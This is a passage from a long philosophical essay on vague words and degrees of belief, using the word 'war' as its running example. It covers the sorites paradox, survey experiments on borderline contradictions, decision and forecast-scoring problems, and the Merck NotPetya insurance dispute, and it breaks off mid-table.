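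A narrower set avoids both problems. With a starting range from 0.01 to 0.99, three green marbles raise the lowest credence to 0.91. But someone has to choose 0.01, and Rinard points out that this choice is as arbitrary as choosing a single exact credence. There is no sharp line between numbers that are definitely not someone's credence and numbers that might be. Rinard suggests that an interval should imply only that every number outside it is definitely not the person's credence, and nothing about the numbers inside. Many intervals are then correct, and some are more informative than others, but none is the most informative. Rinard suspects that this can't be avoided, and that no formal description of belief is both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

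Lyon similarly thinks that if the urn contains *about* 30 black balls, the credence in drawing a blue one shouldn't be any exact interval, though an interval can still represent it better than a single number. Lyon also considers fuzzy sets, in which probability functions can be members to different degrees, but these need an exact curve to specify the degrees. So Lyon treats single numbers, intervals and fuzzy sets as imperfect models of the same vague credence. A single number summarises where the credence lies, and an interval summarises how spread out it is.

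The spread should therefore carry information that the single number doesn't, and this can be tested. Lyon asked 350 people 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would free detained journalists by a certain date, and collected a best guess and an interval for each. Giving more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower intervals improved the group's accuracy by about 8% over a simple average on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses improved it by about 5%. This is one experiment with a modest effect, and its questions were about events, not the meanings of words, but it gives a practical reason to ask people for both a number and a range.

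Lyon's reply to Rinard's learning problem is less satisfying. Lyon holds that someone with no evidence should have no credence at all, so the reasoner never starts from the full range. But a learner needs some starting point before it can update on the first marble, and Lyon accepts that how to match a credence to the first evidence is still an open question.

### Mahtani's vague credences

Mahtani's own proposal keeps ordinary Bayesian theory and treats the word "credence" as vague, in the same way as "resting heart rate". People do have a resting heart rate, but there are many ways to rest, and a person's heart beats slightly faster in some than in others. Nothing settles whether the rate is 75.38 or 75.39 beats per minute, though it is certainly more than 20. Mahtani applies supervaluationism to this. On every acceptable way of making "resting heart rate" precise, a person has exactly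 one rate, so it is true that they have one, but no single number is their rate on every one.

In the same way, it can be true that the reasoner has a precise credence in war between A and B, even though no number is definitely that credence. The credence is 0.118 on one sharpening of "credence" and 0.126 on another, but it is below 0.2 on every sharpening.

For a single statement, Mahtani's account looks much like a set of probabilities. The two proposals differ more when someone compares people or times. Suppose a reasoner's credence covers the range from 0.10 to 0.14, and a colleague's covers 0.12 to 0.16. A set belongs to one person at one time, so to say whether the colleague is more confident, defenders of sets need an extra rule for matching the functions in one set with those in the other. On Mahtani's account, each sharpening of "credence" gives both people a number, and the colleague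 is definitely more confident if the colleague's number is higher on every sharpening. This can happen even when the ranges overlap, because a sharpening that raises one person's number may raise the other's too.

Mahtani also claims an advantage on higher-order vagueness. If vague boundaries are a reason to replace a single function with a set, then the set's own vague boundaries are a reason to replace it with a set of sets, and so on, with each theory more complicated than the last. Mahtani can say that "acceptable sharpening" is also vague and keep the original account. This reply relies on the same kind of endless series as Keefe's, so anyone who found that series unconvincing for "war" will find it unconvincing here.

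The proposal removes one reason for distrusting weights, because exact weights no longer imply that a reasoner's mind contains an exact quantity, just as a doctor's note of "75" doesn't imply that a heart has one exact resting rate. But the proposal doesn't help anyone choose the weights. A forecaster who has to enter one number on a form can write 0.12 or 0.13, and on Mahtani's account neither would be definitely wrong.

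## Combined statements, and what people say about borderline cases

It rarely matters whether a forecaster writes 0.12 or 0.13 for a war between A and B. Theories of vagueness differ by much more when a sentence combines two borderline statements.

Suppose two clashes are identical except that 60 people died in one and 200 in the other. A reasoner puts a weight of 0.5 on thresholds for "war" of up to 60 deaths, 0.2 on thresholds from 61 to 200, and 0.3 on higher ones. Its credence in "that was a war" is then 0.5 for the first clash and 0.7 for the second. A degree theorist could use the same numbers as degrees of truth. Someone who follows Field's rule from 2000 and is certain that both clashes are borderline gives the statement a credence of 0 in both cases.

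| Statement about the smaller clash | Weighted definitions | Min and max rules | Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a war | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It was a war or it wasn't | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It was a war and it wasn't | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It was a war and the deadlier clash wasn't | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| It wasn't a war and the deadlier clash was | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sentence "the smaller clash is a war but the deadlier one is not" is absurd, while "the deadlier clash is a war but the smaller one is not" is sensible. The weighted definitions give the absurd sentence 0 and the sensible one 0.2, which is the weight on thresholds between the two death tolls. The min rule gives the absurd sentence 0.3. Field's rule gives both sentences 0 and distinguishes them only through their denials. Someone who follows it fully believes that the absurd sentence is false, but has no belief that the sensible one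 is false.

### Penumbral connections

Fine called ties of this kind penumbral connections, meaning logical relations that hold between statements even when each statement is borderline. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both borderline, and so is "it is pink and it is pink", which only repeats itself. But "it is pink and it is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. If that is right, no rule can determine the status of an "and" sentence from the status of its parts alone, since both of these sentences join two borderline statements.

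"War" and "peace" behave in the same way if nothing can be both. Assigning weights to definitions keeps the two mutually exclusive, because any definition loose enough to count a clash as a war also stops it from counting as peace.

The argument assumes that such combinations are plainly false, which philosophers have seldom defended. *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley 2011) notes that Fine dismissed true contradictions about borderline cases in a single sentence, and that several later writers offered little more.

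Ripley himself is a dialetheist, meaning that he thinks some contradictions are true, including these. His logic has three values, 1, 0.5 and 0, and combines them by the min and max rules, so a borderline contradiction gets 0.5. He reads 0.5 as "both true and false", so people may assert the contradiction. Some philosophers use the same arithmetic but read 0.5 as "neither true nor false", which implies that nobody should assert it.

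### The sorites paradox in numbers

If the sorites row now runs from 1 to 1,001 deaths, and war is equally likely to begin at any of the 1,000 steps, the premise that a given step makes no difference has a probability of 0.999, because it is false only if the boundary is at that step. Edgington's account gives the premise a verity of 0.999 too.

The probability that all the premises are true is 0, because the boundary has to be somewhere and so exactly one premise must fail. This means the premises are not independent, so it would be wrong to multiply 0.999 by itself a thousand times and get 0.37. Shorter runs of premises are more likely to be true. The first ten are all true with probability 0.99, and the first 500 with probability 0.5. People can therefore be right to trust any single step, and even a short run of them, without having any reason to believe the conclusion.

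The steps also differ in probability for a reasoner who works through them in order. Suppose the reasoner learns that 991 deaths don't make a war. Only ten possible boundaries remain, so its credence that 992 deaths don't make one either is 0.9. Once it learns that 1,000 deaths don't make a war, its credence that one more makes no difference is 0. Before the reasoner learned anything, the premise about that last step was as probable as each of the others.

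Other theories locate the fault elsewhere.

| View | A premise near the middle of the row | "War begins at one of these steps" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted definitions | 0.999 | 1 |
| Epistemicism | True, unless this is the unknown boundary | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True |
| Min and max rules | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Ripley's logic | Both true and false | Both true and false |
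| Field's rule | 0 | 1 |

For a supervaluationist, every sharpening has a boundary, but different sharpenings put it at different steps. So it is true that there is a boundary, but it isn't true of any particular step that it is the boundary. Field's rule gives a similar result, but it assigns no credence to any premise near the middle, so it doesn't explain why each of those premises seems so hard to deny.

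The min and max rules have a related problem, since they make the middle premises only half true. Degree theorists can do better with the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule for conditionals. It makes "if P then Q" fully true unless Q is less true than P, in which case the conditional falls short of full truth by the difference. Each step, written as "if n deaths aren't a war, n + 1 aren't", is then 0.999 true, and the shortfalls add up as they do on Edgington's account.

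Ripley's logic accepts all the premises but blocks the reasoning. If conflicts with 201 to 800 deaths are borderline, "800 deaths make a war" and "800 deaths don't make a war" are each both true and false. The premise "if 800 deaths don't make a war, then 801 don't" is read as "either 800 deaths make a war or 801 don't", which is true because "800 deaths make a war" is true. But "801 deaths don't make a war" is only false. So modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", can lead from true premises to a conclusion that is only false.

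That is a serious drawback, because a lawyer who accepts that a clash was a war, and that any war triggers a treaty, wants to conclude that the treaty applies, and borderline clashes are what lawyers argue about. Weighted definitions keep the inference and show how doubt builds up over many uses of it. But they also require the reasoner to be certain that one death somewhere in the row makes the difference between a clash that is not a war and one that is, which degree theorists found impossible to believe.

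It isn't clear how compelling ordinary speakers find the sorites paradox. Huang argues that people are not consistently susceptible to sorites reasoning when they use vague words to sort things into categories. If so, a theory of everyday speech may have less need to explain why the premises seem compelling than philosophers have assumed.

### Experiments on borderline judgments

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson and colleagues studied how people represent vague words by asking 652 students at Italian universities for cutoffs. One group gave the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and another gave the greatest height at which it is false. The averages in the first trial were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, according to Alxatib and Pelletier in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011). When the researchers asked about "tall" and "not tall" without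 mentioning truth or falsity, the averages in one trial were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm.

Both results show a gap between the heights people call tall and the heights they call not tall. If borderline men were both tall and not tall, the two ranges should overlap. To explain the gap, Bonini and colleagues, who included Williamson, proposed that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know, and would rather leave a man unclassified than classify him wrongly.

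But a supervaluationist expects the same gap, so we can't use the averages to choose between the two explanations. In *Vagueness, logic and use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) also found several flaws in the method, and their revised experiments did not reproduce the results.

Alxatib and Pelletier asked about combined statements directly. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from 5'4" to 6'6". The students read four statements about each man, in random order, and marked each statement as true, false or "can't tell". These are their answers for the 5'11" man.

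| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Acceptance of "both" and "neither" peaked at this height. Many students accepted the two descriptions together, including 22 of the 41 who chose "neither". Later experiments confirmed that people accept both descriptions, and found that they clearly prefer "neither".

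Few students answered "can't tell", which counts against the explanation by ignorance and caution. Someone who believes in a hidden boundary and wants to avoid mistakes should often say "can't tell" about the man's height and never say that he is both tall and not tall. But students may have avoided "can't tell" because it sounded like giving up, and over a third of them were not native speakers of English, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

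Ripley used shapes instead of people. He showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the distance between them shrinking from pair to pair. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The four sentences were:

- The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square.
- The circle both is and isn't near the square.
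- The circle neither is near the square nor isn't near the square.
- The circle neither is nor isn't near the square.

About half the students, 76 of them, gave ratings that rose towards the middle of the series and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions should. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. The average ratings for each pair understate how strongly students agreed with the contradictions, because students disagreed about which pair was the best borderline case. The highest of these averages was 4.1, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so on their own they appear to support a theory on which contradictions are at most half true.

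### Whether speakers change definition in mid-sentence

People might accept "it was a war and it wasn't" because they use a loose definition for the first half and a strict one for the second. The sentence would then only look like a contradiction.

The speaker has to choose definitions that make both halves of the sentence true, because random changes of definition can't account for the results. If a person independently picks a random definition for each half, and the definitions that make the clash a war have total weight p, the sentence is true with probability p × (1 − p). This is 0 for clear cases and rises in the middle, like Ripley's ratings, but it never exceeds 0.25.

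Ripley's shorter sentences further constrain the explanation, because they contain "near the square" only once. In "Mona sees you, and Louie does too", Mona and Louie must see the same person, even if the speaker turns to a different listener halfway through. If "near" changed its meaning as "you" does, people should have accepted the shorter sentences less often, but Ripley found no significant difference. He concludes that any change must be in how people apply a single meaning. They might judge one half, remember only the verdict, and then judge the other half by a slightly different standard.

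Independent evidence suggests that standards move this easily. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) had people name the colours of squares that changed gradually from green to blue or from yellow to orange, in either direction. People tended to switch colour names early, so they were more likely to call an in-between square "blue" if they had started from green than from blue. The effect disappeared when people matched colours instead of naming them, which suggests that their use of the words shifted, not their perception.

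Égré (2017), in *Vague judgment*, builds a similar probabilistic model, in which people perceive a quantity such as height with some noise and compare it with a criterion they can move. The model yields the observed patterns of acceptance for "tall and not tall" without treating the contradiction as true.

It is even easier to switch definitions with "war" than with words for height or distance, which each vary along one scale. An undeclared clash can be a war by a definition based on death toll and not by one that requires a declaration. Snider argues in *Using Tautologies and Contradictions* that useful contradictions restrict the context as part of their literal meaning, much as if the speaker had added "in one way" and "in another". If people accept "it was a war and it wasn't", that would therefore be weaker evidence of true contradictions than if they accept "he is tall and not tall".

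### A pragmatic explanation

Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that listeners choose between two readings of a vague word. A man is tall on the strict reading if he is tall on every sharpening of the word, and on the loose reading if he is tall on at least one. Listeners prefer the strict reading, which is more informative, unless it would make the sentence trivially false. The man of 5'11" is therefore neither "tall" nor "not tall" on the strict reading. But nobody could be "tall and not tall" on that reading, so listeners use the loose one, which makes the phrase mean roughly "borderline".

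The pragmatic account explains why, of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 rejected both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". A theory can't allow these answers if it gives the words one constant meaning and makes "A and B" no truer than A or B. But a larger group of 19 accepted exactly one of the two simple statements, and on the pragmatic account a borderline man satisfies neither statement on its preferred reading. Explaining those students' answers requires a further assumption, perhaps that they didn't consider the man borderline until the combined statement suggested it.

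Alxatib later turned against a related pragmatic account. *Acceptable Contradictions* (Alxatib, Pagin and Sauerland 2012) shows that it gives the wrong truth conditions for some sentences with "or". Consider "the attack was illegal, or it was a war and it wasn't". Read strictly, the whole sentence isn't trivially false, since the attack may have been illegal. If listeners loosen words only to rescue a whole sentence, they have no reason to loosen "war" here, and the second half contributes nothing. Alxatib and colleagues instead treat the acceptable reading of the contradiction as part of the sentence's meaning. Their theory resembles fuzzy logic, except that the truth value of a sentence with "and" or "or" depends on more than the truth values of its parts, as Fine's argument requires.

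### Whether ordinary speech should bind an ideal reasoner

People also make mistakes about "and" when nothing is vague. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Few people take this as a reason to revise the probability axioms. Someone can also agree with a statement without believing it true. Lawry imagines a witness who describes a suspect of middling height as short. A court wouldn't convict her of perjury, but it needn't think her statement clearly true.

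Culture may affect the answers too. Ripley reports a study by Huss and Yingli (2007) in which Chinese participants were much more willing than Canadians to accept "it's raining and it's not raining" about a borderline drizzle. He suggests that Westerners may learn a norm against contradicting themselves, which would lower their ratings. An equally good explanation is that Chinese participants learn a norm in favour of such statements.

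So the experiments give a reasoner little reason to assign credence to contradictions in its own calculations, but the experiments do matter when it interprets other people. Suppose the reasoner whose credence in limited strikes was 0.46 after B's call-up has learned nothing more by the end of the year, when it hears someone say, "A and B were at war and they weren't." If it uses one definition for the whole sentence and trusts the speaker completely, it gives the remark a probability of 0 and can't apply Bayes' rule.

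Suppose instead that people would say this about limited strikes 45% of the time and about full-scale fighting or no fighting 5% of the time. The credence in limited strikes becomes:

(0.46 × 0.45) / (0.46 × 0.45 + 0.54 × 0.05) ≈ 0.88

The remark is informative, and the reasoner can learn from it without believing any contradiction.

### Which theories the evidence counts against

Epistemicism, supervaluationism and weighted definitions all fix one sharp definition for each sentence, so they describe how people talk poorly unless they also explain why speakers depart from it. The min and max rules fail because they cap the truth of a contradiction at 0.5, while many of Ripley's students agreed completely. A degree theorist could say that a 7 expresses full agreement that something is half true, but would then need a better scale for measuring degrees.

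Some experiments can't distinguish between the theories. When people judged quantified sentences containing vague words, the min and max rules predicted their answers better than two rival fuzzy logics. But a probability distribution over sharp boundaries makes the same predictions for those sentences.

Ripley thinks the two explanations that best fit his results are shifting standards and true contradictions. The line-up study raises a problem for true contradictions. If the man of 5'11" is both tall and not tall, each simple statement is true, yet only three of the 76 students in that study accepted both. Ripley couldn't have seen this problem in his own results, because each of his students rated only one sentence. A dialetheist might answer that people hear "true" as "true and not also false", but then they should hear it that way for the combined statement as well.

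The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody can observe when a person's standard changes. Asking people to name a minimum height and stick to it wouldn't help, because it would remove the vagueness as well as the shifting.

A better test would use penumbral connections. Researchers could show people two borderline men, one slightly taller than the other, and ask whether the shorter man is tall and the taller one isn't. In Ripley's logic that sentence is true, just as "tall and not tall" is true of each man, and under the min rule it is nearly half true. The pragmatic account also allows people to accept it, because listeners should interpret a sentence more loosely when it would otherwise be trivially false. If shifting standards explain the earlier results, people can be expected to reject the sentence, provided that seeing the men side by side makes them apply one standard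 to both. If people did reject it but still accepted "tall and not tall" of each man, that would favour shifting standards and suggest that speakers hold a definition fixed when they compare cases, as the weighted average assumes.

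## Acting and forecasting while the definition is unsettled

A shipping company deciding whether to send vessels past A and B next year doesn't need to know what "war" means. It is worried about missiles, which do the same damage whatever people call the fighting.

Suppose the company has the same credences as the reasoner after B's call-up. The short route past the two countries costs nothing extra in a peaceful year, but the company expects to lose 5 under limited strikes and 40 under full-scale fighting. A detour costs 10 whatever happens.

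| Next year | Credence | Loss on the short route | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale fighting | 0.31 | 40 | 12.4 |
| Limited strikes | 0.46 | 5 | 2.3 |
| No fighting | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 14.7 |

The detour has the lower expected loss, and we can calculate this without deciding what counts as war. If limited strikes count as war, the credence in war is 0.77 and the average loss in a war is about 19.1. If they don't, the credence is 0.31, the loss in a war is 40, and the average loss without one is about 3.3. Either way, the expected loss is 14.7.

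This holds whenever the loss L(v) depends only on the possible world v and not on the definition d:

Σ P(v, d) × L(v), adding over all v and d = Σ P(v) × L(v), adding over all v

The company can misjudge the risk if it starts from the word "war". Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.5 to counting limited strikes as war and announces a 54% chance of war. If the company takes "war" to mean full-scale fighting and multiplies 0.54 by 40, it gets 21.6 and would pay far too much for a detour.

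### When the word has consequences

Suppose a supplier's contract requires it to "suspend deliveries if there is a war". A and B have fought the undeclared clash with 60 deaths, and the supplier's credence that this counts as a war is 0.5. Delivering when it should have suspended costs 10, and suspending when it should have delivered costs 4.

| | If it counts as a war | If it doesn't | Expected loss |
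|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Suspend | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The supplier should suspend. With these costs, it should deliver only if its credence is below 4/14, or about 0.29.

The 0.5 has to be a credence about the reading of "war" that will take effect. If the customer wrote the instruction and will judge the result, that reading is what the customer meant, and if the dispute would go to court, it is how the court would rule. The supplier's own opinion about what war is matters only as evidence of that reading.

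The supplier could also ask the customer. If the answer settles the meaning, the supplier will do the right thing and lose nothing, so asking is worth up to 2, the loss the supplier would otherwise expect. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.7, so asking is worth 1.3.

If p is the supplier's credence that the clash counts as a war, a complete answer is worth the smaller of 10p and 4(1 − p). That value peaks at about 2.9 when p is 0.29, because the two actions are then equally good. So asking isn't always worth most when the supplier is least sure of the meaning, which is when p is 0.5.

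The supplier could have asked before any fighting began, when an answer would have been useful only if a borderline case followed. With a credence of 0.46 in limited strikes, and the same costs if they happened, the answer would have been worth 0.46 × 2 = 0.92. But early answers are more trustworthy, because neither side knows yet which reading will favour it. After the clash, a customer who wants to escape the contract has a reason to call the clash a war.

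### Merck and the NotPetya attack

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through a Ukrainian company's accounting software into the network of the American drug company Merck. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in total. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer.

*Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023), from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes the legal dispute. Merck had 26 property policies that covered all risks except those they specifically excluded. One exclusion was for damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

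The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. A group of law professors and former government lawyers replied that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant armed force between rival states. In May 2023 the court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion requires military action. By then Merck had settled with many of its insurers, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023), but eight had not settled, and about $699 million was still in dispute.

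Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's criticism of the earlier trial ruling, attributes the attack to the military arm of the Russian government. It points out that the trial court ruled against the insurers because the attack wasn't "traditional" warfare, not because the court doubted who was responsible. A forecaster who knew everything about the malware would still have had to predict how judges would interpret "hostile" and "warlike".

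Predicting how the judges will rule is also different from estimating what most people mean by those adjectives. Under New Jersey law, courts read exclusions narrowly, the insurer must show that an exclusion applies, and the insured party gets the benefit of any real ambiguity. Suppose a forecaster thought that 60% of competent speakers would call NotPetya a hostile action, but gave a 0.7 chance that the judges would find the wording ambiguous. Merck would win if they did, so the insurers' chance of winning would be at most 0.3. In fact, the court went further and held that the plain language didn't support the insurers' reading.

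The trial judge noted that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and could have changed the wording, but didn't. With clearer wording, the insurers could have set a premium that matched the risk, Merck could have looked for other cover, and both could have avoided years of litigation. These benefits would have been worth less than $699 million to the two sides together, because most of that sum would have moved from one to the other.

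The insurers appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court, where business groups filed the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023).

### When nobody will rule

Sometimes there is no resolver to predict. Suppose the supplier only promised to suspend deliveries in a war, and nobody will ever rule on whether it kept its word. Williams (2017) points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that promises, laws and contracts can turn almost any borderline word into an unclear obligation. The losses of 10 and 4 now measure how bad it is to break the promise and how bad it is to suspend deliveries needlessly.

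An epistemicist thinks there is an unknown fact about whether the clash was a war, so they can average the losses as before. Averaging looks odd to someone who thinks there is no such fact. An expected loss of 5 normally means something like a 50% chance of losing 10, but on this view no future event or discovery would settle whether the loss is 10 or 0.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, explores the problem with a thought experiment. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and a person called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha, who cares only about himself, can give up some money now to make Omega rich.

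| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega isn't Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If a fair coin decided whether Alpha survived, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But Alpha already knows every relevant fact, and Williams sees no formula for combining the two columns. Williams considers several other rules, which would lead the supplier to different choices.

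| Rule | Advice to the supplier | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the definitions | Suspend | Whether there is any fact to be unsure of |
| Do whatever is best on at least one admissible definition | Either | The weights and the sizes of the losses |
| Choose at random, with chances equal to the weights | Suspend half the time | The sizes of the losses |
| Choose the action with the least bad worst case | Suspend | The weights |

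The worst-case rule, which Williams takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, can lead to very cautious choices. If definitions with a total weight of only 0.01 counted the clash as a war, the average loss would be 0.1 for delivering and 3.96 for suspending, but the rule would still require suspending.

Williams prefers the random choice, but it needs a restriction. Suppose Alpha invests, and someone then offers to cancel the deal and return half his money. Cancelling is best if Omega isn't Alpha, so Alpha might accept. He would then end up with +5 or −95, which is 5 worse either way than if he had refused at the start. Williams therefore requires later choices to fit earlier ones. A supplier that suspends deliveries after this clash must also suspend them after the next similar clash.

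In the version Williams finds most attractive, the supplier also decides that the clash was a war. This judgement is arbitrary, but nobody can call it wrong without making an equally arbitrary judgement the other way. Williams thinks such decisions are uncomfortable because the person knows they could just as easily have decided the opposite.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a difficulty for this approach. Suppose someone offers Alpha a small bonus, worth 1, to make the same choice five minutes later. He should obviously accept. But suppose he expects to choose at random when the time comes. If Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 56, whereas investing now is worth 100. If Omega isn't Alpha, waiting is worth −94, whereas refusing now is worth −90. So waiting looks wrong on both definitions. Williams's most ambitious reply is to combine each definition with the assumption that Alpha will later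 choose what that definition recommends. Waiting is then best on both, but Alpha has to ignore what he knows about how he will choose.

The approach also rules out compromise. Suppose the supplier could deliver food but not fuel, with a loss of 2 if the clash was a war and 1 if it wasn't. The average loss is 1.5, the lowest of the three options. But Williams's rule forbids this compromise because it isn't the best option under any definition. Suspending everything is better if the clash was a war, and delivering everything is better if it wasn't. Williams accepts this kind of result even for a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctor may give the best treatment or none, but not a cheaper, mediocre one. That is hard to believe, especially when a supplier is trying in good faith to keep a promise.

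*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) gives a counterexample to Williams's rule. Alice enters a similar machine, and must choose whether the person who comes out will receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch her brother receive $100,000. If that person is Alice, she likes the third option best, because she feels family duty when she is watching. If it isn't, she hates the third option and doesn't care about the difference between the other two. Williams's rule allows her to choose $1, because it is tied for best on the definition that says the person isn't Alice, and no option is best on both definitions. But $20,000 is better for her than $1 on the other definition, and no worse on this one.

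Bales suggests two repairs. Someone who rejects compromise can keep Williams's rule but rule out any option when another is at least as good under every definition and better under at least one. Someone who accepts compromise can add up each option's value across the definitions and choose the option with the highest total. The second rule selects the same option as averaging with equal weights, so a person can average without believing in a hidden fact.

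But the total, like the proportion of definitions that a case meets, depends on which definitions are on the list. With the original four, the total loss is 2 × 10 = 20 for delivering and 2 × 4 = 8 for suspending. Adding the three extra thresholds of 100, 250 and 500 deaths raises the total for suspending to 5 × 4 = 20, so the two actions tie. Adding another strict definition would make delivering the better choice. Bales acknowledges that some sharpenings may deserve more weight than others, which again raises the question of where the weights come from.

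Williams describes another option for degree theorists, which is to choose the action that is most truly permissible. If it is true to degree 0.4 that the clash was a war, they would deliver under this rule, even though wrongly delivering is much worse than wrongly suspending. Averaging the losses seems a better guide. It gives 4 for delivering and 2.4 for suspending, so it favors suspending.

People can avoid the problem more easily by agreeing in advance how to treat borderline cases. New Jersey's rule that ambiguity favours the insured does this for insurance, and a promise could state that only a clear war counts. People would still disagree about whether some cases were clear, but they would have a default for the other borderline cases.

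### Reporting a forecast

A forecaster can't serve both the shipping company and the supplier with one number. With the weights on four definitions used earlier, the credence in war between A and B next year was 0.122. Another forecaster might also reach 0.122 by expecting any fighting to be a declared war with thousands of deaths, which makes the chance of war the same under every definition. The first forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of some armed force, and the second thinks there is only a 12.2% chance.

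Reporting a spread as well shows that difference. The standard deviation of the chance across definitions is about 0.10 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. But "0.12, give or take 0.10" doesn't show which definition produces which chance. Readers may also think the spread comes from thin evidence about the two countries, unless the forecaster explains that it comes from the unsettled definition.

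Giving a separate probability for each definition avoids both problems. The first forecaster would report 0.30 for any armed force, 0.15 for at least 25 deaths, 0.04 for at least 1,000 deaths and 0.01 for a declaration. Readers can apply their own weights, or ignore the definitions they don't care about. Someone whose threshold is 100 deaths still has to guess, so a forecast of how many people will die is even better. The supplier also needs the probability that its customer or a court will say there was a war, which should be listed separately because it is a forecast about a different event.

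### Scoring when the resolver uses another definition

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where Yes is 1 and No is 0. Lower scores are better. If the chance of a Yes is q and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is:

q × (1 − q) + (r − q)²

The second term is smallest when r equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting their actual credence. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

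A proper score rewards an honest credence in the resolver's ruling. Suppose a forecaster thinks war requires 25 deaths and reports 0.15, but the resolver requires 1,000, for which the chance is 0.04. The expected score is 0.0384 + 0.0121 = 0.0505. The extra 0.0121 is the penalty for using a different definition from the resolver's, and misjudging the chance of the events by the same amount would add the same penalty. A forecaster who doesn't know which of the four definitions the resolver will use, and whose weights reflect that uncertainty, should report the weighted average, 0.122.

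The effect on a single question can be much larger. Suppose one forecaster predicts the clash with 60 deaths and gives war a probability of 0.9, while another expects complete peace and gives it 0.05. If the resolver rules that the clash wasn't a war, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the second gets 0.0025, where lower is better, even though the first understood the situation far better.

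Platforms could annul disputed questions, or split them by scoring the result as 0.5. The next table shows how these options affect a forecaster with credences of 0.31 in full-scale fighting, 0.46 in limited strikes and 0.23 in no fighting, if only limited strikes are disputed. The last column gives the expected score, if limited strikes occur, of someone who was certain they would and reported the best number for that belief.

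| Treatment of limited strikes | Best report | Score for foreseeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Always Yes | 0.77 | 0 |
| Always No | 0.31 | 0 |
| Yes or No, with equal chances | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Split | 0.54 | 0 |
| Annulled | 0.57 | None |

Splitting leads to the same report as an unpredictable ruling but removes the luck. However, a report of 0.5 could come from someone certain of limited strikes or from someone who thinks peace and full-scale fighting are equally likely. Annulling gives no credit for foreseeing limited strikes, even though they were the most likely outcome, so forecasters have no reason to study them.

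Both policies also give people a reason to start disputes. A forecaster who reported 0.9 and is about to lose can cut their score from 0.81 to 0.16 by getting the question split. Annulment can also reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in Yes and can get half of all No rulings annulled, while Yes rulings always stand. If annulled questions add nothing to the total score, the best report is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75. A platform can limit these incentives by listing in advance which outcomes it will split or annul, and by leaving the decision to people with no stake in it. Polymarket's voting system didn't guarantee that voters had no stake.

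### Why vague language survives

It is puzzling that people keep using vague words if they cause this much trouble. The economist Barton Lipman made the puzzle precise in *Why Is Language Vague?* (2009). *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) sets out his argument and a reply to it.

Lipman considers a speaker and a listener who want the same thing but have fewer words than situations to describe. He calls a language vague if the speaker sometimes uses different words for the same situation, such as calling a clash with 60 deaths a "war" on some days and a "skirmish" on others. This can be stable only if both words serve equally well in that situation, so the speaker could always use the same one and lose nothing. Therefore, for every stable vague language, there is a precise one that does at least as well.

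Égré and Spector object to the definition of vagueness because a square is both a rectangle and a rhombus, and choosing between those words at random would not make either of them vague. They think a word is vague when its meaning leaves something unspecified, such as the minimum height for "tall" or the margin in "around 40".

Using that definition, Égré, Spector and two colleagues showed in 2023 that a vague word can be more informative than any precise alternative of a similar kind. In their example, a speaker is unsure how many people attended an event, and attendance comes in multiples of ten. The listener starts with equal credence in each possible attendance from 0 to 80 and doesn't know how wide a margin the word "around" allows.

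| Number attending | Speaker's credence in each number | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | Listener's, after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 or 50 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
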